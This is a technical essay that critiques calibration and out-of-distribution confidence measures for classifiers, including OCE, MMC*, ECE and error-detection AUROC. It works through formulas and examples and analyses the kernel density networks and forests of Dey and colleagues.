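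Images from new classes can also carry information about the old ones. A photograph of a wolf belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, but it looks much more like a dog than like a ship, so its likelihood is not the same under all ten. Tian and colleagues divided the CIFAR-100 classes into ten groups by how close their names are in meaning to the CIFAR-10 class names, and found that images from the closer groups were harder to separate from CIFAR-10. OCE sets the same target, 0.1, for a wolf and for a house number. The equal-likelihood derivation does not support that target for the wolf, though one can defend it on the grounds that "dog" is still the wrong label.

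### Identical probabilities for different reasons

An ambiguous ID input and an OOD input can get the same probabilities. To use the example from *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023), a classifier trained on equally many cows and camels can reach an OCE of 0 on screwdrivers even if it cannot tell them from blurry cows. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) identifies this as a weakness of training networks to give every class the same probability on OOD inputs.

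Their remedy uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. They aim for logits of roughly 5 on ID inputs and −5 on OOD inputs. With three classes, an ambiguous ID image could then have the logits (5, 5, 5) and an OOD image the logits (−5, −5, −5). The softmax function gives 1/3 for every class in both cases, but the sum of the exponentials is about 445 for the ID image and 0.02 for the OOD image, so the sum can be used to tell them apart. OCE depends only on the probabilities, so it would be the same if the OOD image had the logits (5, 5, 5).

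### Other targets for OOD confidence

The prior is one of several targets in use. Kong and colleagues define calibration on OOD data as a probability of 1/K for every class, regardless of class frequencies. Meinke and colleagues also use 1/K, to express that the input is uninformative. With equal priors, this target is the same as OCE's. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, OCE's target is (0.9, 0.1) and the 1/K target is (0.5, 0.5), a difference of 0.4 for each class.

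Whether 1/K or the largest class prior is the better confidence depends on whether the inputs have correct labels, even if the inputs don't reveal them. Suppose a scanner fails and produces blank images of patients, 90% of whom are healthy. Each patient still has a correct diagnosis, and predicting "healthy" is right 90% of the time, so the calibrated confidence is 0.9, and 0.5 (1/K for two classes) would be too low. A photograph of a screwdriver has no correct diagnosis, so accuracy can't justify either value, but 1/K has the advantage of not requiring the priors.

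Kong and colleagues use 50 confidence thresholds up to 0.5 instead of averaging the distance from 1/K. For each threshold, they flag every input with lower confidence and calculate how well the flags identify OOD texts. A text classified with 0.6 confidence is never flagged, so this measure, like OCE, depends on the actual confidence values. Unlike OCE, it also depends on the confidence for ID texts, because these can be flagged by mistake.

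A third convention counts every prediction on an OOD input as an error, so the target confidence is 0. With equal priors, the resulting average is OCE + 1/K, which is 0.50 for the four house numbers. A standard classifier cannot reach this target because its confidence is at least 1/K. The following table compares the three conventions on one ten-class and one two-class example.

| Target for the confidence | Ten equal classes, confidence 0.60 | Priors 0.9 and 0.1, output (0.9, 0.1) |
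|---|---|---|
| Largest prior (OCE) | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 1/K | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Some classifiers have a separate output for "none of these". Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz give every OOD input this extra label and measure calibration error on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. High confidence on an OOD input can then be correct. For example, a classifier that gives "none of these" a probability of 0.95 on 100 inputs is calibrated on them if 95 are OOD. OCE is unsuitable for such a classifier because correct rejections add to the sum. If the maximum includes the extra output, correctly rejecting a house number with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.85. If the maximum covers only the ten original classes, rejecting it with complete certainty sets their probabilities to 0 and still adds 0.1.

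A classifier with a reject option usually calculates a separate score for how unusual an input is and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that such a system always accepts or rejects with complete certainty. For example, a common threshold rejects the 5% most unusual ID inputs in a validation set, giving each a probability of 1 for "none of these", even though they all belong to known classes. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz instead label those 5% as "none of these" and learn from them how to weigh the score against the logits, so that the probability of rejection can take any value between 0 and 1.

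### Inputs that could be ID or OOD

The targets above assume that an input is definitely OOD, but a classifier often cannot be sure of this. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best output for a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. They analyse the training loss of a method called Outlier Exposure, which encourages the right label on ID images and equal probabilities on a set of OOD training images. Let p(i | x) be the probability that input x is ID, and p(y | x, i) the probability of class y if it is. The output that minimises the expected loss is

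$$p^{*}(y \mid x) = p(i \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, i) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i \mid x)\big)$$

This is an average of the ordinary ID prediction and the uniform prediction, weighted by how likely the input is to be ID. If the out-of-distribution training images had the class priors as their target instead of equal probabilities, P(y) would replace 1/K.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also analyse a classifier with an extra class for OOD inputs. Its best output for an ordinary class is p(i | x) p(y | x, i), and for the extra class it is 1 − p(i | x). The table shows both solutions for ten equal classes and an image whose top class would have probability 0.9 if the image were ID.

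| Probability of being ID | Best confidence, no extra class | Amount above 0.1 | Top ordinary class, with extra class | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two extreme targets in the bottom row are 1/K for a classifier without an extra class and 0 for the ordinary classes of a classifier with one. The middle row matters more for OCE. If an OOD image looks equally likely to be ID or OOD, even the best possible output has a confidence of 0.50, so the image adds 0.40 to the sum. A classifier could lower this only by also lowering its confidence on ID images that look the same, which would make it underconfident on those images. An OCE of 0 is therefore the right goal only for OOD inputs that can always be distinguished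 from ID ones.

The best confidence also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose an image has the same probability density under the in-distribution and OOD data. If half of all inputs are OOD, p(i | x) is 0.5 and the best confidence is 0.50. If 1% of inputs are OOD, p(i | x) is 0.99 and the best confidence is about 0.89. OCE averages over OOD inputs alone, so its target is 0.1 in both cases. Meinke and colleagues train their detector as if half of all inputs were OOD, but they call this highly conservative and also try versions that assume a smaller share.

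The formula describes an ideal classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real training may approach this ideal infinitely slowly. The OOD inputs a classifier receives in use may also differ from those in training, and then the learned p(i | x) can be wrong.

### Dey and colleagues' reasons for a new measure

Dey and colleagues introduced OCE because ECE needs labels, which their OOD inputs lack. They regard ECE as a substitute for when the true posteriors are unknown. In simulations where they know the true distribution, they compare the classifier's probabilities with the true ones directly. They assume that the true posterior for OOD inputs equals the prior and is therefore known, so OCE also compares the classifier's probabilities with the true ones directly.

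This is a good reason not to use ECE, but MMC does not need labels either. With equal priors, as in all the image experiments, OCE only adds a meaningful zero point to MMC. This helps when comparing a ten-class network with a hundred-class one, although the maximum OCE still differs between them. With unequal priors, OCE also detects confidence that is too low, but it ignores which class the confidence belongs to.

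They also argue that a well-calibrated classifier can detect OOD inputs, while a good detector may be badly calibrated. The second claim is right because detection depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, but the first does not always hold. If 70% of patients are healthy and most ID scans reveal little about the illness, a calibrated classifier will have a confidence near 0.7 on both those scans and OOD ones, so its confidence cannot separate the two groups.

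They respond to the objection that a simple detector could output the priors whenever it flags an input. They reply that such a system would not necessarily be calibrated on ID inputs, and that its output would jump to the priors, while a calibrated classifier's output should change gradually as inputs become less familiar. The reply is reasonable, but OCE does not measure gradual change. Its target is the same for every OOD input, however close that input is to the ID data, so a perfect detector that outputs the priors would have an OCE of 0 even if the classifier behind it were badly overconfident on ID inputs.

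Dey and colleagues say they know of no earlier researchers besides Meinke and colleagues who explicitly addressed OOD calibration. But Kong and colleagues defined OOD calibration for text classifiers in 2020, together with calibration on ID data, and proposed a training method for both. Their target of 1/K equals OCE's when the classes are balanced, so the idea behind OCE predates the term.

### The choice of OOD test set

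An OCE value depends on both the classifier and the OOD inputs used to test it. One CIFAR-10 model that Dey and colleagues tested has an OCE of 0.28 on random noise and 0.87 on house numbers. The same model would score about 0.58 on a test set with equal numbers of each, and about 0.34 on one with nine noise images for every house number.

How a test set is built can favour some models over others. ImageNet-O, a set of OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, consists of images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident, because its creators wanted difficult examples. This selection alone tends to give a ResNet-50 a high OCE on the set, and a very different network may look better than it would on images chosen without regard to any model.

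OOD test sets can also contain ID images by mistake. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets used with ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of these classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

| OOD test set | Share of images that were ID |
|---|---|
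| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the mistakes involve whole categories. Places has a category "hayfield", for example, while ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". Others are accidental, such as a plane in a picture from the category "sky".

These mistakes count against better classifiers. In one image of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A weaker ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but with low confidence, so a test that treats the image as OOD rates the ResNet-50 higher. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector seemed to have wrongly accepted did contain ID objects.

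The consequences for OCE follow from the fact that it is an average. If a share q of the test images is actually ID, the measured value with equal priors is

$$\text{OCE}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - q)\,\text{OCE}_{\text{clean}} + q\,\Big(\text{MMC}_{\text{ID images}} - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

A hypothetical ideal ImageNet classifier gives every class 0.001 on truly OOD images, and on all other images it is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.9. Its OCE is 0 on a clean OOD test set. On Places, where 59.5% of the images are contaminated, its OCE is 0.595 × 0.899, or about 0.53. A poor classifier with a confidence of 0.3 on every image has an OCE of about 0.30 with or without contamination, so it wrongly ranks above the ideal classifier on Places. On OpenImage-O, where contamination is 4.9%, the ideal classifier's OCE is only 0.04 and the ranking is correct. These contamination rates are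 for ImageNet's OOD test sets, and they may be quite different for the CIFAR and SVHN images that Dey and colleagues use.

To avoid the problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes, and checked every image by hand for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose varied and difficult classes because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter. Even on a clean set like this, OCE is an average over chosen images, and a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images in actual use may be higher or lower.

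## How MMC* is defined and what a high value means

MMC* is the average confidence of a classifier's errors on labelled ID test points. Let W be the set of points that the classifier gets wrong, and |W| their number. Then

$$\text{MMC}^* = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} C_i$$

MMC* is a network's average confidence on the inputs it misclassifies. A network that misclassifies four photographs with confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45 has an MMC* of 0.70, regardless of its confidence on the photographs it gets right. Dey and colleagues define the measure in words and treat lower values as better.

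A classifier can have a high MMC* even if it is perfectly calibrated. Such a classifier gets 2% of its predictions at 0.98 confidence wrong, and each of those errors has a confidence of 0.98.

### MMC* under perfect calibration

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, a prediction with confidence C is wrong with probability 1 − C. Errors make up a share 1 − a of all predictions, so their mean confidence is

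$$\text{MMC}^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]}{1-a} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]-\mathbb{E}[C^2]}{1-a}$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over all predictions, right and wrong. Calibration also makes the mean confidence equal to the accuracy, so 𝔼[C] = a. The variance of the confidence, Var(C), is 𝔼[C²] − a². Replacing 𝔼[C²] with a² + Var(C) gives

$$\text{MMC}^* = \frac{a - a^2 - \text{Var}(C)}{1-a} = a - \frac{\text{Var}(C)}{1-a}$$

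For a given accuracy, the MMC* of a calibrated classifier therefore depends only on how much its confidence varies. The table shows results on 1,000 inputs for a constant classifier, which has the same confidence on every input, and a split classifier, which has two levels of confidence.

| Classifier | Confidence | Inputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.98 | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
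| Split | 1.00 | 960 | 960 | 0 |
| Split | 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Both classifiers are 98% accurate, and both have an ECE of 0 because the share of correct predictions equals the confidence at every level. But the constant classifier has an MMC* of 0.98, while the split classifier has an MMC* of 0.50. The formula gives the same values. The constant classifier's variance is 0, so nothing is subtracted from 0.98. The split classifier's variance is 0.0096, which divided by the error rate of 0.02 gives 0.48, and subtracting that from 0.98 leaves 0.50.

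The two classifiers are equally well calibrated but not equally useful. If a person checks every prediction with a confidence below 0.9, the split classifier sends 40 inputs for checking, and these include all 20 errors. The constant classifier sends none, and with a threshold above 0.98 it would send all 1,000. MMC* thus also reflects how well confidence separates errors from correct predictions. Write m for the mean confidence on correct predictions. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, m is a + Var(C)/a, so the gap between the two means is

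$$m - \text{MMC}^* = \frac{\text{Var}(C)}{a(1-a)}$$

This is 0 for the constant classifier and 0.49 for the split one.

With ten classes and an accuracy of 0.98, a perfectly calibrated classifier can have any MMC* from 0.10 to 0.98. MMC* is lowest if the classifier is certain about most inputs and has a confidence of 0.10 on the rest, and highest if it has the same confidence on every input.

If a classifier's MMC* is above its accuracy, the classifier is overconfident at some confidence level, unless the gap is due to chance variation in the test set. Let a be the accuracy and r the share of predictions at confidence C that are right. If the classifier is nowhere overconfident, r is never below C, so the average of C(1 − r) over all predictions is at most the average of r(1 − r), which is at most a(1 − a). The average of C(1 − r) is also MMC* times 1 − a, so MMC* is at most a. Of the 27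 MMC* values that Dey and colleagues report, only one is above its classifier's accuracy. The other 26 values are not enough to tell whether the classifiers are overconfident.

### Confident errors and a small ECE

The mean confidence over a whole test set combines the confidence on correct predictions with the confidence on errors:

$$\overline{C} = a\,m + (1-a)\,\text{MMC}^*$$

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives

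$$\overline{C} - a = (1-a)\,\text{MMC}^* - a\,(1-m)$$

Confidence on errors raises mean confidence relative to accuracy, and confidence below 1 on correct predictions lowers it. This equation holds for every classifier, calibrated or not. For the split classifier, both terms on the right are 0.01, so they cancel.

The same calculation works within each bin of ECE. For bin B_m,

$$|B_m|\big(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big) = \sum_{\text{wrong in } B_m} C_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{right in } B_m} (1 - C_i)$$

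The last sum is never negative, so the left side is at most the total confidence of the errors in that bin. Adding up the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, then dividing by the number of test points, gives a bound that holds for any choice of bins:

$$\text{overconfident part of ECE} \le (1-a)\,\text{MMC}^*$$

Since MMC* is at most 1, overconfidence can add at most 0.40 to the ECE of a classifier that is 60% accurate, 0.02 at 98% accuracy and 0.001 at 99.9%. A 98% accurate classifier whose confidence is always 1 reaches this limit. Its ECE is only 0.02, but its MMC* is 1, and its confidence is useless for finding the 20 errors in every 1,000 predictions. Real classifiers come close to this. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Dey and colleagues, a method called ODIN has an ECE of 0.02 and an MMC* of 0.97.

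Underconfidence has a different limit, a(1 − m), which can be large even for a very accurate classifier. If a classifier is 98% accurate and has an ECE of 0.07, at least 0.05 of that comes from underconfidence. A user worried about confident errors would learn little from such a classifier's ECE, whether high or low.

### Weaknesses of MMC*

Lowering every confidence improves MMC*. Any temperature above 1 does this, because dividing the logits by it reduces the largest probability unless all logits are equal. Suppose someone halves the distance between each of the split classifier's confidences and 0.10, the minimum for ten classes. The confidence of 1.00 becomes 0.55, and 0.50 becomes 0.30. MMC* improves from 0.50 to 0.30, although the predictions and their ranking by confidence don't change. ECE rises from 0 to 0.44, because the classifier's confidence is now only 0.55 on 960 inputs that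 it classifies correctly.

MMC* is also hard to compare between classifiers, because each classifier's value is an average over its own errors. Suppose a network misclassifies 40 of 1,000 photographs, 20 at a confidence of 0.9 and 20 at 0.5. Its MMC* is 0.70. An improved version correctly classifies the 20 photographs that the first had misclassified at 0.5 and is otherwise identical. Its MMC* rises to 0.90, which looks worse even though it makes half as many errors.

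One remedy is to multiply MMC* by the error rate, which gives the total confidence on the errors divided by the number of test points. In the example, this product falls from 0.028 to 0.018, so the improved network correctly gets the better score. Another remedy is to average only over the photographs that both networks misclassify, which gives 0.90 for each network. The problem also arises in practice. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, the accuracies that Dey and colleagues report correspond to about 194 errors for the parent model and 255 for KDN, the version that their calibration method produces.

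With so few errors, MMC* is a noisy estimate. If the confidences of 194 errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their mean is 0.2/√194, or about 0.014, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.03. With 20 errors, the interval would be about ±0.09. Dey and colleagues repeat each experiment with five random seeds and report the spread between runs, but that spread does not include the uncertainty from the choice of test photographs.

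MMC* is undefined for a classifier that makes no errors, because the formula would divide by 0. It is also unstable when there are very few errors. A network that makes a single error, at a confidence of 0.99, has an MMC* of 0.99 even if it classifies the other 9,999 photographs correctly.

Mistakes in the test labels also matter more for accurate classifiers. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", a network that confidently predicts "cat" appears to make a confident error. Suppose that 20 of a network's 200 apparent errors come from wrong labels and each have a confidence of 1.00, while the 180 real errors have a mean confidence of 0.60. The measured MMC* is then 0.64.

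### Counting errors above 99.7% confidence

An average can also hide a few extremely confident errors among many uncertain ones. The overconfidence calibration error of Mackowiak and colleagues covers only predictions with a confidence of at least 99.7%. It is the share of these predictions that are wrong, divided by 0.3%, the largest error rate that such confidences allow. If 1.1% of them are wrong, the result is about 3.7.

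On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 scored 6.75, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.0% among its most confident predictions. Mackowiak and colleagues' generative classifiers, which estimate how likely an image is under each class, scored between 3.87 and 5.12, which corresponds to error rates of about 1.2% to 1.5%. The ResNet was still the most accurate of these models, at 77.4%, compared with 67.3% to 76.3% for the others. Mackowiak and colleagues' version of ECE, which covers the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, barely differed between models, at 0.16% or 0.17%.

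MMC* is a classifier's mean confidence on its errors, whereas the measure of Mackowiak and colleagues is the error rate among confident predictions. Apart from chance variation, a calibrated classifier scores at most 1 on their measure whatever its accuracy, so a higher value indicates overconfidence. MMC* has no such threshold, because a calibrated classifier can have an MMC* as high as its accuracy.

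A drawback of OCE is that it depends on one threshold. The classifier that is always certain and 98% accurate has an OCE of 6.7, and the split classifier has an OCE of 0 because all 960 of its most confident predictions are right. But a classifier that gives every input a confidence of 0.99 and is 98% accurate has no OCE, because it makes no predictions above the threshold. It is still overconfident on every input, and its MMC* is 0.99.

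### Better calibration can make errors harder to find

Failure prediction, also called misclassification detection, means using confidence to find a classifier's own errors. The user accepts predictions whose confidence is at or above a threshold and rejects the rest. AUROC for this task compares the confidence of correct predictions with that of errors. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that popular calibration methods, which might be expected to help, often made errors harder to detect.

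The experiments used several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without methods known to improve calibration. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies confidently. Label smoothing gives the right class a target probability somewhat below 1 and shares the remainder among the other classes. The table shows results for two networks on CIFAR-10, with AUROC averaged over three training runs.

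| Training | ResNet-110: ECE | ResNet-110: AUROC | DenseNet: ECE | DenseNet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.041 | 0.908 | 0.030 | 0.929 |
| Mixup | 0.030 | 0.869 | 0.014 | 0.912 |
| Focal loss | 0.016 | 0.907 | 0.014 | 0.923 |

Mixup improved ECE on both networks but reduced AUROC. Focal loss improved ECE even more on the ResNet with almost no change in AUROC, so better calibration does not always reduce AUROC noticeably. Label smoothing reduced AUROC the most, to 0.819 on the ResNet. Zhu and colleagues also averaged the error rate among accepted predictions over every possible share of accepted inputs. This average rose from 1.0% with standard training to 2.5% with label smoothing.

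The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing reduced the ResNet's AUROC from 0.850 to 0.829. It also depended on the measure. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the CIFAR-10 ResNet trained with mixup accepted 41% of its errors, slightly fewer than the 45% with standard training. Zhu and colleagues report a similar overall pattern on ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 with 70.2% accuracy.

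Temperature scaling hardly changed the results. A temperature chosen on validation data made error detection slightly worse, and even the best temperature for the test set improved it only negligibly. This is expected because, with two classes, dividing the logits by a fixed temperature cannot change the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can change a little because confidence then depends on several differences between logits.

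Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to lower confidence on correct predictions. Mixup and label smoothing made these predictions underconfident, and label smoothing also made their confidences overlap more with those of errors. The equation for mean confidence shows why ECE can still improve. At 98% accuracy, correct predictions outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so a small reduction in their confidence can bring the overall mean down to the accuracy.

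ECE and MMC* can both improve while error detection fails completely. Suppose a classifier is right on 980 inputs with a confidence of 1.00 and wrong on 20 with a confidence of 0.99. Its ECE is 0.02 and its MMC* is 0.99. Its AUROC is 1 because every error has lower confidence than every correct prediction. Changing all the confidences to 0.98 lowers ECE to 0 and MMC* to 0.98, but it also lowers AUROC to 0.5.

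In a later extension, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that OOD detection methods often cause the same problem. These methods are meant to give ID inputs high confidence and OOD inputs low confidence, but they also made classifiers underconfident on ID inputs they classified correctly. A method can therefore reduce OCE and still make ID errors harder to find. The AUROC values that Dey and colleagues report are for separating ID from OOD inputs, so they cannot rule out that problem.

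As a remedy, both papers propose training methods that search for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. These methods are meant to reduce confidence on errors while maintaining it on correct predictions, and the 2024 paper also reports improvements in calibration and OOD detection. The 2023 experiments used only convolutional networks. Dey and colleagues use pretrained vision transformers in their image benchmarks, where calibration methods may affect error detection differently.

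### What to report with MMC*

The following table brings together the examples with 98% accuracy. No single column is enough to judge a classifier by.

| Confidence | ECE | MMC* | Mean confidence when right | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 for everything | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 for 960 inputs, 0.50 for 40 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.55 for the same 960, 0.30 for the 40 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
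| 1.00 for everything | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 when right, 0.99 when wrong | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The classifier with confidences of 0.55 and 0.30 has the best MMC*, but its mean confidence on correct predictions and its ECE both show that all its confidences are low. Only AUROC differs much between the last two rows. A threshold of 0.995 flags every error in one of those rows and none in the other.

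Accuracy should also be reported, because it determines how many errors MMC* averages over and limits how much overconfidence can contribute to ECE. The number of errors and an interval for MMC* would show whether a difference between two classifiers could be due to chance. Like MMC*, AUROC for errors depends on which inputs each classifier gets wrong, so neither is fully comparable between classifiers that make different errors.

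Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show that accuracy and ECE can be misleading without other measures. They took a vision transformer that was 85.14% accurate on ImageNet and replaced its confidence on every image with a constant, the accuracy they had estimated on 10,000 separate images. They then compared this version with the original and a temperature-scaled version on 40,000 test images.

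| Version | ECE | Average cross-entropy loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between each class's probability and the outcome (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), summed over the classes and averaged over the images. The constant version has by far the best ECE, but the worst loss and Brier score. Its loss is high because it spreads the remaining probability of about 0.15 evenly over the other 999 classes. When the prediction is wrong, the right class has a probability of about 0.00015, which gives a loss of 8.8. Its MMC* would be about 0.85, the same as its confidence on all other images.

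Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting the loss or the Brier score alongside ECE. They prove that such scores split into a calibration error and a "sharpness gap", which reflects how much information about the classes the classifier's output has lost. A constant output can remove the calibration error, but it makes the sharpness gap large. They add that AUROC for errors can also be used to detect such an output.

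A simpler Brier score, which depends only on confidence and on whether the prediction is right, has a direct connection to MMC*. It adds (1 − C)² for a correct prediction and C² for an error. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the expected value at confidence C is

$$C(1-C)^2 + (1-C)C^2 = C(1-C)$$

For a calibrated classifier with accuracy a, this Brier score averages (1 − a)·MMC* over all predictions, so it ranks calibrated classifiers of equal accuracy in the same order as MMC*. The constant classifier scores 0.0196 and the split one 0.0100. Lowering the split classifier's confidences to 0.55 and 0.30 improves its MMC* but raises its Brier score to 0.206. The Brier score therefore guards well against artificially low confidence. It does not replace AUROC, because the classifiers in the last two rows of the table of examples have almost the same Brier score, 0.0200 and 0.0196.

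## Simulations and tabular data

Dey and colleagues introduced OCE to judge two calibration methods of their own, the kernel density network (KDN) and the kernel density forest (KDF). Each starts from a trained classifier (the parent model), a ReLU network for KDN and a decision forest for KDF. Both keep the parent's polytopes but replace its function on them with Gaussians (bell curves), so the probabilities return to the class priors far from the data. OCE measures how far a classifier's confidence is from the largest prior, so some of the good results below follow directly from the design.

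### Comparing polytopes

Fitting begins by passing every training point through the parent. In a forest, the method records the leaf that the point reaches in each tree. In a network, it records all activation paths. An activation path takes one unit from each layer, with each unit recorded as 1 if its output is positive and 0 otherwise. Two points with identical records lie in the same polytope. The method ignores polytopes that contain no training points.

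In a forest, the similarity K of two points is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. In a network, it is the share of activation paths on which all their 1s and 0s agree. Dey and colleagues call 1 − K the geodesic distance. In their forest example, one point reaches leaf 2 in the first tree and leaf 3 in the second, and another point reaches leaf 3 in both. They reach the same leaf in one of the two trees, so K is 0.5. In their network example, the first point has the record 111 on all four paths, and the second has 001, 011, 101 and 111. Their records match only on the last path, so K is 0.25.

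A network with four layers of 1,000 units has 10^12 paths, but K can be computed without listing them. A path agrees only if every unit on it does, so K is the product of each layer's share of agreeing units. If 90% agree in each of four layers, K is 0.9^4, or about 0.66. This product could become too small to be useful in deep networks. Dey and colleagues checked this on a two-feature simulation and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With random weights, K fell steadily as they added layers. After training, it stayed relatively high for points of the same class.

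### From Gaussians to probabilities

The geodesic distance is 0 for any two points in the same polytope, so the method distinguishes them by fitting a Gaussian to the training points in each polytope. The Gaussian's centre is the mean of those points, and its width along each feature comes from their variance plus a small constant that keeps the width above 0. The Gaussian does not include correlations between features.

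In large networks, nearly every training point is alone in its polytope. A single point has no variance, so the small constant alone sets the width of its Gaussian. It also has only one label, which would make the class proportions in its polytope 0 and 1. The method therefore also counts labels from training points in other polytopes, each with weight K^(γ log n), where n is the number of training points and γ is chosen on held-out data. With 10,000 training points and γ = 1, a similarity of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.38 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.002.

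For a new input x, the method finds the polytope r whose centre is nearest in geodesic distance and uses only that polytope's Gaussian. The estimated likelihood of x under class y is

$$\hat{f}_y(x) = q_{ry}\,G_r(x) + \frac{b}{\log n}$$

Here G_r(x) is the height of the Gaussian at x, q_ry is the share of class y's training points that belong to polytope r (after borrowing), and b is a positive constant. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the class frequencies in the training data:

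$$\hat{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat{f}_y(x)\,P(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{f}_k(x)\,P(k)}$$

In this sum, K is again the number of classes. Fitting compares every training point with every other, and the model stores a centre and a set of widths for each populated polytope. Dey and colleagues report that training took 200 seconds on a laptop for a network with 40,000 units and 10,000 training points, but they call storage a key limitation for very large datasets.

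### Why confidence returns to the prior

All classes use the same Gaussian, which makes the result easy to rearrange. Write c for b/log n, S for the sum of q_rk P(k) over the classes, and s_y for q_ry P(y)/S, which is the proportion of class y in the polytope. Then

$$\hat{P}(y \mid x) = w\,s_y + (1-w)\,P(y), \qquad w = \frac{S\,G_r(x)}{S\,G_r(x) + c}$$

The output is a weighted average of the polytope's class proportions and the priors. As x moves away from the training data in any direction, the height of the Gaussian falls to 0, so w does too and the output approaches the priors. The proof requires Gaussians with nonzero, bounded widths. The formula resembles the ideal output that Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues derived for inputs that could be ID or OOD. KDN and KDF in effect treat OOD inputs as spread evenly over the feature space with density c.

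Without the constant, the Gaussian would cancel in Bayes' rule because it multiplies every class equally. Then w would be 1 at every distance, and a polytope in which 90% of points belong to one class would give a confidence of 0.9 however far away the input was.

The next table uses one such polytope as an example. The polytope contains 40 of 10,000 training points, and 36 of the 40 are from the first of two equally common classes. Its Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.05 along each of two features. With the published settings, b is exp(−10⁻⁷), which is almost exactly 1, so c is about 0.11 with natural logarithms. The example leaves out the borrowed labels.

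| Distance from centre | Height of Gaussian | Weight w | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 63.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 38.6 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 8.6 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Even at the centre, confidence is 0.78 instead of 0.90, because the constant also pulls ID predictions towards the prior. The constant vanishes as the training set grows, but going from 10,000 to a million points reduces it by only a third. It matters less near the centres of narrower Gaussians, because they are taller. The limit therefore does not guarantee calibration at ordinary distances.

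In an earlier version of the work, *Deep Discriminative to Kernel Density Networks for Calibrated Inference*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) also prove that the estimated likelihoods approach the true ones as data accumulate, if the polytopes are equal cubes that shrink at a suitable rate. Neither result applies to a training set of a given size, so Dey and colleagues run experiments.

### Two-class simulations

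Dey and colleagues use six artificial problems, each with two equally common classes and 10,000 training points. Five have two features and lie within a square from −1 to 1. In the first of these, called Gaussian XOR, each class occupies two opposite corners of the square. The other four consist of two spirals, two rings, a sine curve with a cosine curve, and a straight line with a cubic curve. The parents are a forest of 500 fully grown trees and a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units. They repeat each experiment ten times.

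Within the square, the true class probabilities are known, which is the great advantage of a simulation. The experiments compare them with the classifier's output using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{y}\sqrt{p_y\,q_y}}$$

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability in both. If the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), an output of (1, 0) has a distance of 0.23 and an output of (0.5, 0.5) has a distance of 0.32. Unlike ECE, the distance needs no bins, and overconfidence on one input cannot cancel underconfidence on another.

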